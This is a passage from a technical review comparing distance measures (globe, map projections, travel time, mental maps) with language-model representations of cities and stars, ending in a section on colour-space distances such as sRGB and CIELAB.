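where the arcsine is in radians. For Tokyo and London, a = 0.019 + 0.446 = 0.465, so √a is 0.682, its arcsine is 0.750, and d is about 9,560 km. The formula needs no special rule for pairs on either side of the 180° line. Tokyo and Los Angeles differ by 258.1° of longitude one way and 101.9° the other, and sin²(Δλ/2) is the same for both.

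The Earth is slightly flattened, and treating it as a sphere typically causes errors of up to 0.3%, according to Movable Type Scripts, a reference site for these formulas. For Tokyo and Los Angeles, that is about 26 km. Tokyo–Keflavík is only 12 km longer in the table, so the table can't reliably show which pair is farther apart. For most sets of cities, the error is too small to matter.

The chord, the straight line through the Earth between the two cities, has length 2R√a, which equals 2R sin(d/2R). The sine increases steadily as the angle d/2R goes from 0° for a single place to 90° for two places on opposite sides of the Earth. A longer great-circle distance therefore always means a longer chord, and the Spearman correlation between the two is exactly 1 for any set of cities. The Pearson correlation for these ten pairs is 0.999, although the chord between opposite points is only 64% of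 the distance over the surface.

Straight-line distances between activations could match chords exactly, because chords are themselves straight-line distances in three dimensions. A network could reproduce them by storing each city's position on a sphere. Straight-line distances cannot match great-circle distances worldwide, however many dimensions the network uses. For example, if four points are evenly spaced around the equator, the first and third are 20,015 km apart, and the second and fourth are each 10,008 km from both. In straight-line geometry, only the midpoint between the first and third is that close to both, so the second and fourth would have to coincide, but they are also 20,015 km apart. If a network did store cities on a sphere, great-circle distance would appear in path lengths along the surface, as in the theorem of Modell and colleagues.

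### Latitude and longitude as a plane

The simplest flat map, used for the "raw plane" column, plots longitude against latitude, with distance calculated as √(Δφ² + Δλ²) in degrees. On it, Tokyo is 258.1 degrees from Los Angeles and 140.7 from London, whereas on the globe it is closer to Los Angeles. This happens because the map's edge, at 180°, runs through the middle of the Pacific. PostGIS's *Geography*, a tutorial for a geographic database, points out that the straight line from Los Angeles to Tokyo on such a map crosses the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. The Spearman correlation with great-circle distance is still 0.92, because only pairs that include Tokyo change rank.

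Moving the edge of the map distorts the distances between other pairs of cities instead. If the edge ran down the Atlantic at 30° west, Tokyo and Los Angeles would be 101.9 apart, but New York and London would be about 286 apart. Measuring longitude the shorter way round whenever Δλ exceeds 180° restores the order of the two Tokyo pairs, but it turns the map into a cylinder.

The raw plane also treats a degree of longitude as equal to a degree of latitude everywhere. A degree of latitude is about 111 km. A degree of longitude is that length times cos φ, which comes to 92 km in Los Angeles, 69 km in London and 49 km in Keflavík. The usual correction is

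d = R √(Δφ² + (Δλ cos φₘ)²),

with the differences in radians and φₘ the average of the two latitudes. The "corrected plane" column uses this formula and takes longitude the shorter way round. The match is close for nearby cities, but Tokyo–Keflavík comes out 37% too long because the shortest route passes near the North Pole, which the formula ignores. Since each pair has its own φₘ, these distances do not come from a single flat map. A researcher who wants one map has to use one latitude for the whole set.

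Mercator's projection keeps east–west positions as they are and stretches the north–south direction to match:

x = λ, y = ln tan(π/4 + φ/2),

again in radians (the table converts the result to degrees). The stretch at latitude φ is 1/cos φ, or 1.2 in Los Angeles and 2.3 in Keflavík. London–Keflavík is 48% as long as Los Angeles–New York on the globe and 72% as long on a Mercator map. For these five cities, however, Mercator and the raw plane put all ten pairs in the same order, and rank correlation could not separate them.

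### How different are the globe and a flat map?

Snyder's manual for the US Geological Survey, *Map Projections* (1987), explains that no projection has the same scale everywhere. Gott, Mugnolo and Colley measured how much this distorts distances in *Map Projections Minimizing Distance Errors*. They placed 30 million random pairs of points on a globe and took the logarithm of the ratio of each pair's map distance to its globe distance. After choosing the best overall scale for each map, they computed the root mean square of these logarithms. Using logarithms makes doubling a distance count as the same size of error as halving it.

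The raw plane has an error of 0.449 and Mercator 0.444, so a typical map distance is too long or too short by a factor of about 1.6. Shrinking all longitudes by the factor for 45° latitude lowers the raw plane's error to 0.390, partly because it brings the two sides of the Pacific closer together. The best world map found, a circular one, has an error of 0.341, which is still a factor of 1.4. The best map of a single hemisphere has an error of 0.083, or about 9%. The flat map and the globe are therefore clearly different hypotheses for cities across the world, but hardly different for cities within Europe.

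"Flat-map distance" is also too vague to test unless the researcher names the projection. *National Geographic* has used the Winkel Tripel for its world maps, and in *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel* (2021), Gott and colleagues found it the best of the established projections when six kinds of error are counted together. But fifteen of the other projections they tested have smaller distance errors.

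Within one mid-latitude country, a suitable map projection gives nearly the same distances as the globe. Snyder notes that, for an area no larger than the United States, even a trained viewer often cannot tell which of two common types of projection a map uses. Chamberlain (1996), in *GIS FAQ Q5.1*, puts the flat-map error at under 20 metres for distances below 20 km at latitudes below 50°.

Treating latitude and longitude as flat coordinates can still put distances within a large country in the wrong order. On the globe, New York is slightly closer to Seattle (3,870 km) than to Los Angeles (3,950 km). On the uncorrected plane, Seattle is farther, at 48.8 degrees compared with 44.9. Correcting all longitudes for 39° north, near the middle of the country, still puts Seattle farther away, at 4,250 km compared with 3,910 km. The formula that Karkada and colleagues used for US states also gives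 the wrong order. The correction overstates the distance to Seattle because the city lies well north of 39°, where degrees of longitude are shorter. Using the average latitude of each pair of cities gives the correct order.

### Travel time by road and by air

To compute driving times, researchers represent the roads as a network of junctions and links. The time to drive each link is its length divided by its speed, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the quickest route between two cities. The speeds can come from live traffic or, where that is unavailable, from speed limits, as in *Efficient Mobility-on-Demand System with Ride-Sharing* (2018). In *SPAR*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used records of real journeys from Alibaba's map service to train a language model that recommends places. They did this because two places can be close in a straight line but hard to reach because of a river,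 an overpass or a one-way road.

The travel time between two cities is the time the quickest connection in the timetable takes, including the wait at each change. The table uses simple assumptions instead of a real timetable: each flight takes half an hour plus the time to cover the great-circle distance at 850 km/h, each change takes two hours, and Keflavík has flights only to London and New York. Tokyo–Keflavík and Tokyo–Los Angeles are almost the same distance apart on the globe, but Tokyo–Keflavík becomes the longest pair by travel time, at 16.5 hours. A direct flight would take 10.9 hours.

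A travel-time matrix needs a date because travel times change. In 2022, British and Japanese airlines stopped flying over Russia, which made the trip between London and Tokyo hours longer. A language model's training text spans decades of timetables, so the researcher has to decide which period the text is most likely to reflect.

The choice of transport matters even more. Of the ten pairs, only Los Angeles and New York are connected by a drive that needs no ferry, train or plane. The researcher can leave out the other nine pairs, choose cities that all have road connections, or allow several kinds of transport in one journey. Giving the nine pairs an arbitrary large number is a poor solution because they would all tie as the farthest, and the correlation would mostly measure whether the activations separate the two American cities from the rest.

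### Making travel times symmetric

Travel times often depend on direction. One-way streets lengthen some drives, and the prevailing wind makes flights from New York to London shorter than flights back. RSA uses only the entries on one side of the diagonal, so the researcher needs one number per pair.

Either the average of the times in the two directions or the larger time can serve as the distance, because both obey the detour rule for a metric if the quickest one-way times do. The smaller time can break the rule. Suppose it takes one hour to reach city B from either A or C, but ten hours to get from B to either of them. If the quickest route between A and C goes through B, it takes 11 hours each way. Taking the smaller time for each pair puts B one hour from both A and C, so the trip through B appears to take two hours, while the distance between A and C is still 11 hours.

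Departure times cause a similar problem. Halpern (2015), in *A Travel-Time Metric*, describes a road from A to B that takes 10 minutes at 5 pm and an hour at any other time, and a road from B to C that takes 10 minutes at 10 am and an hour otherwise. A third road goes from A to C in 45 minutes. If a researcher records the best time of day for each pair, the detour through B seems to take 20 minutes, but nobody can complete it that quickly. Halpern shows that averaging over departure times can break the rule too.

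His solution takes the travel time of the quickest route for each departure time, then the longest of these times over the whole period, and finally the longer of the two directions. He proves that the result is a metric, provided that some route exists between every pair in both directions at all times. However, it describes the worst departure time, not a typical one. RSA does not require a metric, so an average over an ordinary week seems a reasonable choice for cities.

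### Why travel times may not fit a map

Travel times can form a metric and still not fit on a flat map. For example, three cities might each be one hour from a hub airport and two hours from one another through the hub. On a flat map, the hub would have to lie halfway between the first and second cities and also halfway between the first and third, which would put the second and third in the same place. Adding dimensions to the map does not fix this, just as it does not for the four points on the equator.

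The square roots of these travel times, 1 and √2, do fit, though. The hub can be at the origin, with each city one unit along its own perpendicular axis. Distances in a network with this layout would have a perfect rank correlation with the travel times.

Researchers have tried to draw maps of travel time with multidimensional scaling, a procedure that places points so that their distances match a given table as closely as possible. *Learning Isometric Embeddings of Road Networks using Multidimensional Scaling* (2025) calls the results time-distance maps. *Long-Range Connections in Transportation Networks* (2010) applied the procedure to the US highway network, with higher speeds on long-range connections. The resulting map folded, bringing the east and west coasts closer together.

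Fast roads also make the number of places within reach grow faster with travel time than it would on a plane. On a plane with a constant speed in every direction, the area within reach grows as the square of the travel time. *Scaling laws in the spatial structure of urban road networks* found that the number of junctions within reach grows faster than that in every city network it examined. Adding dimensions can make room for the extra junctions. *Efficient Mobility-on-Demand System with Ride-Sharing* used 18 dimensions to approximate the distances in a road network, with an average error of 5%.

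A network's activations have far more than 18 dimensions, so the distances between them could match travel times even though those on a flat map don't. A linear probe for latitude and longitude is the wrong test for this because it predicts only two coordinates.

### Distances in people's mental maps

People who write about cities do not remember them as a globe or a flat map would place them, which is a reason to consider targets that are not physical. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, asked people for the direction from one place to another. Most thought that Reno, Nevada, is east of San Diego, California, but it is to the west. They seem to have inferred this from the positions of the states, since Nevada as a whole lies east of California. Stevens and Coupe proposed that memory is hierarchical, and that people store the relation between two places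 directly only if both belong to the same larger unit.

*Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) reviews similar errors in judgements of distance. Residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, mentally grouped the town's landmarks partly by function, such as university buildings and shops. They underestimated distances within a group relative to distances between groups. Barriers and detours made people overestimate the straight-line distance between two points.

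A simple way to include a border effect in the target is to add a constant β to the great-circle distance between cities in different countries. The result is still a metric. In the table, any β above about 2,050 km would make Los Angeles and New York the closest pair, ahead of London and Keflavík. A researcher should fix β in advance or estimate it on other cities, because fitting it to the cities being tested would give this target an unfair advantage over other targets.

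Other distortions are harder to put in a matrix. In one experiment that Tversky describes, students judged an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. In another, people in Ann Arbor imagined themselves on the east or west coast of the United States, and exaggerated the distances between cities near that coast. Tversky doubts that people make all their judgements from a single coherent map.

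Mental maps of travel time also vary with experience. In *Latent learning and the formation of a spatiotemporal cognitive map* (Khademi and Saedi, 2019), 90 students made repeated trips through a simulated road network of 67 links. Their ability to recognise parts of the network depended on the number of trips, their driving experience and how much travel times varied across the network. A target based on human judgement should therefore come from many people's ratings of the cities in the study, with the question and the point of view held constant.

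## Which of these distances do representations of cities follow?

Probes can locate cities fairly accurately from a language model's activations, but few studies have tested which distance the activations follow. Most studies assume a single target, usually latitude and longitude on the raw plane, and report how well it fits. The few relevant results favour a globe over the raw plane. The most direct comparison uses stars instead of cities, and its result depends on the prompt.

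### Probes for latitude and longitude

The first attempts located cities only roughly. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "She moved to X". They trained probes to predict each city's latitude and longitude from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 km, so the probes could place a city on the right continent but not in the right country.

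Word2vec, an older model, did about as well as the newer models. A linear probe on its vectors had an error 50% lower than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. The reduction was 56% for the best of the newer models, the large version of BERT. When the probe was a small neural network, the reduction was 67% for word2vec and 59% for BERT.

Larger models gave far better results. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names through Llama 2, a family of Meta models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The places included cities, lakes and buildings, all with Wikipedia articles that had at least 5,000 views over three years. They trained a linear probe on the last token of each name and tested it on other places. In the largest model, the R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain) was 0.91. A small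 neural network used in place of the linear probe did only slightly better, at 0.93. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the accuracy.

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) repeated this with smaller models from many families, and found that R² rose steadily with size. Larger models have longer vectors, which give the probe more weights to fit. To check that this did not explain the trend, Godey et al. doubled the length of the vectors by repeating them, and the scores became slightly worse. This is a weak check because, unlike the extra dimensions of a larger model, the copies give the probe no new directions to use.

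All three studies assumed the raw plane and tried no other target. An R² of 0.91 does not favour the plane over the globe. Suppose a network stored places only as points on a sphere, and the places lay evenly along the equator except for a 90° gap in the Pacific. The best linear prediction of longitude from those points would have an R² of 0.90, compared with 0.61 if there were no gap. A flat map therefore fits well partly because so few places lie near its edge.

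### Is the map in the activations or in the probe?

A probe can also produce a map from activations that don't contain one, just as it could recover numbers from a network that gave each number its own dimension. In Gurnee and Tegmark's example, the network has a separate direction for each country. A probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude or longitude, which would place every location at the centre of its country.

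To test this, the researchers left out one whole country at a time when training the probe, then used the probe to predict the locations of places in that country. They did the same with US states and New York City boroughs. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

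| Places | R², random split | Proximity error, random split | Proximity error, whole area left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, by country | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| United States, by state | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City, by borough | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

A probe using only country directions could not locate a country it had never seen, so the 0.16 is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, the probe put left-out countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence for a map, because directions for larger regions could have the same effect. For example, a direction for Scandinavia would help a probe trained on Sweden to place Norway.

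About a quarter of the world place names included a state or province, which the researchers moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". This kept the state's name out of the last token, but the activation for "County" can still include information from "Iowa" through attention.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that respond to location, and tested what the 7-billion-parameter model uses them for. When they set one such neuron to zero, the words in Wikipedia that became hardest to predict were mostly about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. When they did the same to another neuron, several of the words were "Europe". So the model uses these neurons, but they may track climate or continent, both of which vary with latitude and longitude.

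### Distances between activations

Comparing distances directly, as RSA does, avoids some of these problems. If each country only had its own direction, all countries would be equally far apart, and RSA would find no match. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) used RSA to compare representations of 100 countries with the shortest distances between them over the Earth's surface. It tested two models with under 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and did not try any other kind of distance in this comparison.

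For each country, Chen and colleagues computed Kendall's correlation between its distances to the other countries on the globe and its distances to them in the activations. The average was 0.20 to 0.21, depending on how they measured activation distance. A correlation of 0.21 means that if we pick two other countries at random, the one closer on the globe also has the closer activation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was significant for only 5 of 20 countries, and they do not regard the result as conclusive.

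Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts a levelling off for far-apart items, which could also lower a rank correlation across continents. Such a low score therefore does not show that a different distance would fit better.

A comparison within continents should suffer less from this. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) compares the cosine distance between representations of city names with the distance as the crow flies, one continent at a time, again without testing an alternative distance. It reports that the models reflect proximity less well in regions that appear little in the training text. The best match came from GeoLM, a model further trained on sentences generated from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. But GeoLM scored close to zero when asked to name a city's country, so a model can match distances well without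 having usable knowledge of geography.

Decoupes and colleagues also looked for regions that are too close to the rest of the world, or too far from it, using the index

(1 + activation distance) / (1 + geographic distance),

with geographic distances scaled to run from 0 to 1. They found Oceania surprisingly close to everywhere else, and Africa and Eastern Europe isolated. Some of this may come from the index. For RoBERTa, one of their models, Liétard and colleagues had found average cosine distances of 0.08 between cities in the same country and 0.11 between cities in different countries. With values like these, the top of the fraction hardly changes, and the index mostly falls as geographic distance rises. Remote Oceania would then look too close to everywhere, whatever its activations were.

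### Testing the globe on cities

Chen and colleagues also made the first attempt to compare the globe with the raw plane. They trained some probes to minimise errors in degrees and others to minimise great-circle error. For each probe, they then moved each city's activation in the direction that reduced the probe's error and checked whether a separate classifier became better at naming the city's country. In DeBERTa-v2, the great-circle probes raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.025 more than the others did. In GPT-Neo, the two kinds of probe gave similar gains.

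Chen and colleagues conclude that the models represent the real geometry of the Earth. Their comparison of two kinds of probe doesn't establish this, because both output latitude and longitude and differ only in how training measures error. Great-circle error treats 179° east and 179° west as close together and gives less weight to differences in longitude near the poles. A probe trained with this more sensible measure could do better whether or not the activations are arranged like a globe.

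The edits are better evidence that the models use information about location. When the researchers pushed the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan and China, though not enough to change its answer. When they asked GPT-Neo itself to name the country, edits that reduced the probe's error raised GPT-Neo's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while edits in the opposite direction reduced it almost to zero. The large drop is hard to interpret because a big enough push in many directions could damage the answer, and this test had no random edits for comparison.

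In the blog post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained a linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places, to predict each place's x, y and z coordinates on a globe. The average error on held-out places was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. The post doesn't compare this with the error of a flat-map probe.

Still, activations that held only latitude and longitude could not have produced this result. For places at 40° north, spread evenly over 270° of longitude, the best linear prediction of x, y and z from latitude and longitude would have a typical error of about 2,900 km. The activations must therefore contain something more, which could be the country. The model could name the country of every remaining place, because the author had removed the roughly 7,000 places where it could not. In a country the size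 of France, a probe that always predicted the centre would rarely be wrong by more than 600 km.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether text-embedding models represent longitude as a loop. They divided the world's best-known populated places into three stretches of longitude, one of which crosses the 180° line. For each stretch, they built an axis by subtracting the vectors of places at one end from those of places at the other, then ranked the places in between by cosine similarity to it. The correlations below are for a Google model and compare this ranking with the true west-to-east order.

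| Stretch, going east | Longitude covered | Kendall | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 93° | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 121° | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 146° | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the raw plane, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the stretch. The axis would separate the two sides of the Pacific correctly but reverse the order of the cities within each side. With ten cities on each side, Kendall's correlation would be only 0.05.

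Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle, but did not fit one. The ranking depends on whether a city is more similar to the places at one end of a stretch or the other. Since no stretch covers more than half the Earth, any model with similar vectors for nearby cities could produce the right order without storing a circle. The inputs also included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", which could help separate the two sides of the Pacific.

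### A sphere against a star chart

The night sky allows a sharper test because stars surround the Earth on all sides, with no gap like the Pacific. Astronomers give positions in the sky by declination, which works like latitude, and right ascension, which works like longitude. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether language models arrange the sky as a sphere or as a flat chart with these two coordinates as its axes. Their 188 objects were the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. (Storan and colleagues' results on the night sky, described earlier, also concern 188 objects and seven models.)

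They put each object into 25 prompts about closeness, such as "sky maps place X near", and ran these through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and reduced it to its first few principal components, usually eight. A linear regression trained on all the other objects then predicted the object's position on a sphere of radius 1.

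At the best layers, six of the seven models reached an R² between 0.65 and 0.85 and a median error between 12° and 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the predictions were off by roughly one constellation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the exception, even though it gave coordinates accurate to within 1° for over 70% of the objects when asked. Other models that reason before answering gave similarly accurate coordinates. The models therefore have far more precise information about the sky than this part of their activations shows.

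Predicting points on a sphere accurately doesn't rule out a flat chart, because some coordinates are nearly the same on both. For objects spread evenly over the sky, the sphere's vertical coordinate, which is the sine of the declination, has a correlation of 0.995 with the declination itself. The clearest difference is in right ascension, which jumps from 360° to 0° at the edge of the chart, as longitude does at 180° on the raw plane.

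Berdnikov and Liokumovich used squared distances to separate the two hypotheses, since these add up across perpendicular coordinates. For each coordinate, they built a matrix of squared differences between objects, after scaling the coordinate to a variance of 1. They then fitted the activation matrix M as a weighted sum,

M ≈ β₁M(x) + β₂M(y) + β₃M(z) + β₄M(right ascension) + β₅M(declination),

where x is the vertical coordinate and y and z are the other two coordinates on the sphere. They left out constellations that cross the edge of the chart. Because x and declination are almost identical, the regression cannot divide the weight between them reliably, so the researchers counted the two together and assigned them to neither side.

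Right ascension received a weight of zero or below, while y and z kept a large weight. If the models followed the flat chart, right ascension should have contributed to the distances. The weights are therefore good evidence against this particular chart in the first eight components. They don't exclude other flat maps, such as a pair of circular maps for the northern and southern sky, or a flat chart in components with less variance.

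The study also tested for a true three-dimensional map, in which stars further from Earth would lie further from the centre. A star's distance from the centre had no consistent relationship with its distance from Earth. Distance from the centre depended mainly on the type of object, with constellations further out than stars. In many models, the difference between stars and constellations accounted for more variance than any sky coordinate.

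Constellations may also play the same role as countries do on Earth. Orion alone has seven stars bright enough for the list, so when the regression predicts one of them, it has been fitted to the other six and to Orion itself. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a stricter test. The successful models did no worse on constellations than on the other objects, which counts in the study's favour because many constellations have no star on the list.

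The result depends heavily on the prompt. With generic prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the first eight components contained almost no trace of the sphere, and the first 32 contained a weak one that faded in later layers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose the closeness prompts partly because they worked better than more varied ones.

One possible reason is that the prompt "sky maps place X near" leads the model to output a neighbour's name next. Two stars in the same part of the sky have similar neighbours, so their activations could be similar because the model is computing similar answers. The sphere would then be a result of the task, as with the days of the week in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. The researchers leave open whether the sphere's directions correspond to particular output words.

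Gurnee and Tegmark found that the prompt mattered much less for places on Earth, but their probe could use every dimension of the activation. Such a probe may also be able to recover a star's location under a generic prompt, even when the location accounts for too little variance to affect the distances much.

### Networks trained on a known map

With a pretrained model, nobody knows which distance the activations should follow. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on a flat world. This world contained 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number and placed on a plane using its longitude and latitude as coordinates. The networks learned from the answers to geometric questions about the cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three, and were never given the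 coordinates.

Park trained networks on seven tasks separately. Networks could not learn one task, deciding whether two line segments cross, when trained on it alone. Linear probes could recover the coordinates from networks trained on each of the other six, but the activations had very different shapes. The angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet, compass directions produced separate clusters, and distance produced thread-like structures. So even when a network was trained only to compute flat-map distances, its activations did not form a flat map. By CKA, they were also particularly unlike the activations of networks trained on other tasks.

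Training on several tasks made the networks more alike. Average CKA between networks with no task in common rose to about 0.85 in the later layers when each was trained on two or three tasks. When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, its first principal components showed a recognisable map of the world. A pretrained language model also learns many tasks, so there is some reason to expect a map in its activations. But the single-task networks show that a poor match with one target matrix is weak evidence of a match with another.

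In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, on sentences about 1,024 invented places in a square 100 km wide. Each sentence gave the straight-line distance and compass bearing between two of the places. After this training, distances between activations correlated strongly with straight-line distances on the map. The bearings may explain why this result differs from that of Park's distance task, since a distance and a bearing together fix one place's position relative to another.

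### Language, fame and co-occurrence

Even a genuine match between activations and geography can come from other things that nearby cities share, such as their country. Liétard and colleagues found that in word2vec, cities in the same country had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries. In GPT-2 the averages were almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.89, probably because its activations lie in a narrow cone. Since cities in the same country tend to be close together, a model that only grouped cities by country would match any of the geographical distances to some extent. The similarity between neighbouring US states suggests that country is not the whole explanation.

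Language is another possible cause, and none of these studies held it constant. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-Neo's representation of the United States is close to that of Canada and far from that of Iran, but most Americans and Canadians also share a language. The same study used city names in their original spelling and added the name of the district, so names from neighbouring countries may have shared letters and tokens. Lisbon is about 500 km from Madrid and nearly 8,000 km from São Paulo, but it shares its language with São Paulo. Pairs like these could help separate the effects of distance and language.

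Fame affects how accurately a probe can place a city. Godey and colleagues counted country names in a sample of the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and found that errors were lower for places in countries named more often. Errors did not correlate with population. Larger Pythia models were more accurate on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries. Errors were high in South America, South Asia and Oceania. Oceania's errors may come partly from using longitude as a target, because the region lies on both sides of the 180° line. Fame could also distort distances between representations, since a model may have similar activations for many little-known cities, wherever they are.

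Co-occurrence is more a way for the model to learn geography than a rival explanation. Decoupes and colleagues cite 2009 work by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan, which found that the co-occurrence of place names in large corpora can be used to estimate the distances between them. Godey and colleagues cite a later study by Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from co-occurrence in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, earlier work of this kind covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Word2vec's performance in the study by Liétard and colleagues is further evidence that co-occurrence contains a good deal of geographic information.

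Decoupes and colleagues suspect that cities in regions that few texts cover are rarely mentioned with their neighbours and more often with foreign cities. If so, no single function of distance could describe all regions, and a target matrix that fits European cities might not fit African ones.

### Travel time

How often two cities appear together in text could depend more on travel connections than on distance in kilometres. Liétard and colleagues give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but often appear together because of the bridge between them. If a model's activations for these two cities were closer than those for pairs equally far apart without such a link, that would be evidence for travel time over great-circle distance.

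None of these studies compares the activations of an ordinary pretrained model with travel times. The nearest experiment is in the second half of the study by Xia and colleagues, who trained the same small Qwen model on the quickest routes between their invented places, along a grid of roads with different speeds. One version was trained only on routes, without the sentences about distances and bearings, and it still learned roughly where the places were. A small neural network could predict their coordinates from the Qwen model's activations with an average error of 11 km, compared with 39 km before the training.

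This doesn't show that the activations follow travel time, because the probe was trained to predict coordinates. The model had also only partly learned the roads. When the researchers replaced one road in a planned route with another, a version trained on both kinds of text chose a valid next road only 12% of the time.

Travel time and straight-line distance are also hard to tell apart on a grid. If all the roads were equally fast, travel time would be proportional to the distance along the streets, |Δx| + |Δy|, which has a correlation of 0.98 with straight-line distance for random points in a square. The roads in the experiment differed in speed by at most a factor of 1.5, whereas a motorway, a mountain range or a missing flight connection can change travel times between real cities much more.

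## How far apart are two colours in RGB, in CIELAB and in other colour spaces?

Three numbers are enough to specify a colour because the eye has three types of cone, the cells that respond to coloured light. Two lights look the same if each type of cone responds equally to both, even if their spectra differ. But the three numbers don't determine the distances between colours. We can add colours by mixing lights, but Griffin and Mylonas (2019) point out in *Categorical colour geometry* that this only lets us compare the sizes of parallel differences. For example, we can say that one step from grey towards red is twice as long as another, but not whether it is longer than a step from grey towards white. Every colour distance needs a further rule for comparing differences in different directions.

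### Screen values and amounts of light

The simplest rule uses the numbers that drive a screen. In sRGB, the usual standard for displays and web images, a colour has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the distance between two colours is

√(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²).

These values are not proportional to light. A pixel with all three values at 128 emits only 22% as much light as a white one. To get the amount of light, we divide each value by 255 to get c, then compute

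c/12.92 if c ≤ 0.04045, and ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 otherwise.

The results are light-linear RGB values, which are the right ones for physical calculations such as mixing two lights. Distances differ a good deal between the two versions. In sRGB, the grey at 128 is halfway between black and white, but in light-linear RGB it is 3.6 times as far from white as from black.

People see this grey as roughly halfway, so sRGB values are already partly perceptual. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) chose sRGB partly for this reason when they measured human colour vision in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*. A researcher who wants a physical target matrix should therefore use light-linear values. These still depend on the screen's red, green and blue primaries, so a screen with different primaries would give different distances between the same lights.

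### Hue circles and cone signals

HSV (hue, saturation, value) transforms RGB values to separate the kind of colour from its brightness. With R, G and B scaled from 0 to 1, value is the largest of the three, and saturation is the difference between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest. Hue is an angle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. This separation helps in finding objects in images. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shaded an orange disk from dark to bright and tried to pick it out by colour. A range of hues recovered the whole disk, but a fixed range of RGB values missed the dark side.

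The shorter distance around the hue circle ignores saturation and value, so red and a pale pink can be zero apart. It is also undefined for greys, which have no hue. To include all three dimensions, a researcher can treat HSV as a cylinder and place each colour at (S cos H, S sin H, V), but this exaggerates distances between colours near black. The 8-bit sRGB colours (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both look black, but they have full saturation and hues 120° apart, so their distance in the cylinder is 1.73, while black and white are only 1 apart. Multiplying S by V first turns the cylinder into a cone and reduces the distance between the two near-blacks to 0.007.

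Vision scientists often use a cone-opponent space, whose axes approximate the signals that the retina sends to the brain. In the best-known version, DKL, one axis adds the responses of the long- and medium-wavelength cones, the second subtracts one from the other, and the third compares the short-wavelength cones with the other two. Apart from the choice of origin, this is a linear transformation of light-linear RGB. Distances depend on how the researcher chooses to scale the axes relative to one another. *HoOPOE* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the space is not designed to make equal distances look equal. *Importance of hue* (Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner, 2025) reports that the smallest visible difference in it is larger for saturation than for hue, especially among orange colours.

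### Converting sRGB to CIELAB

Two lines of research led to a colour space with more uniform distances. One used the Munsell chips, painted samples that Albert Munsell devised in the early twentieth century to vary in hue, lightness ("value") and strength of colour ("chroma") in steps meant to look equal. The other measured the smallest colour differences that people can see. In 1942, David MacAdam found that the colours people could not tell from a given colour formed an ellipse on the standard colour chart, and that the ellipse's size and direction varied across the chart. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) designed CIELAB to reduce this variation.

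The conversion starts from light-linear R, G and B between 0 and 1. The first step expresses the colour in XYZ, an earlier CIE space that describes which lights match:

X = 0.4124R + 0.3576G + 0.1805B

Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

Z = 0.0193R + 0.1192G + 0.9505B.

Y is the luminance, or the light weighted by the eye's sensitivity. Green contributes 72% of the luminance of white and blue only 7%.

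Next, we divide X, Y and Z by their values for white, which are 0.9505, 1 and 1.0890, and apply a cube root to each result:

f(t) = t^(1/3) if t > 0.008856, and 7.787t + 0.1379 otherwise.

The straight line for small t prevents the cube root from becoming infinitely steep at black. The last step combines the three results:

L* = 116 f(Y) − 16

a* = 500 (f(X) − f(Y))

b* = 200 (f(Y) − f(Z)).

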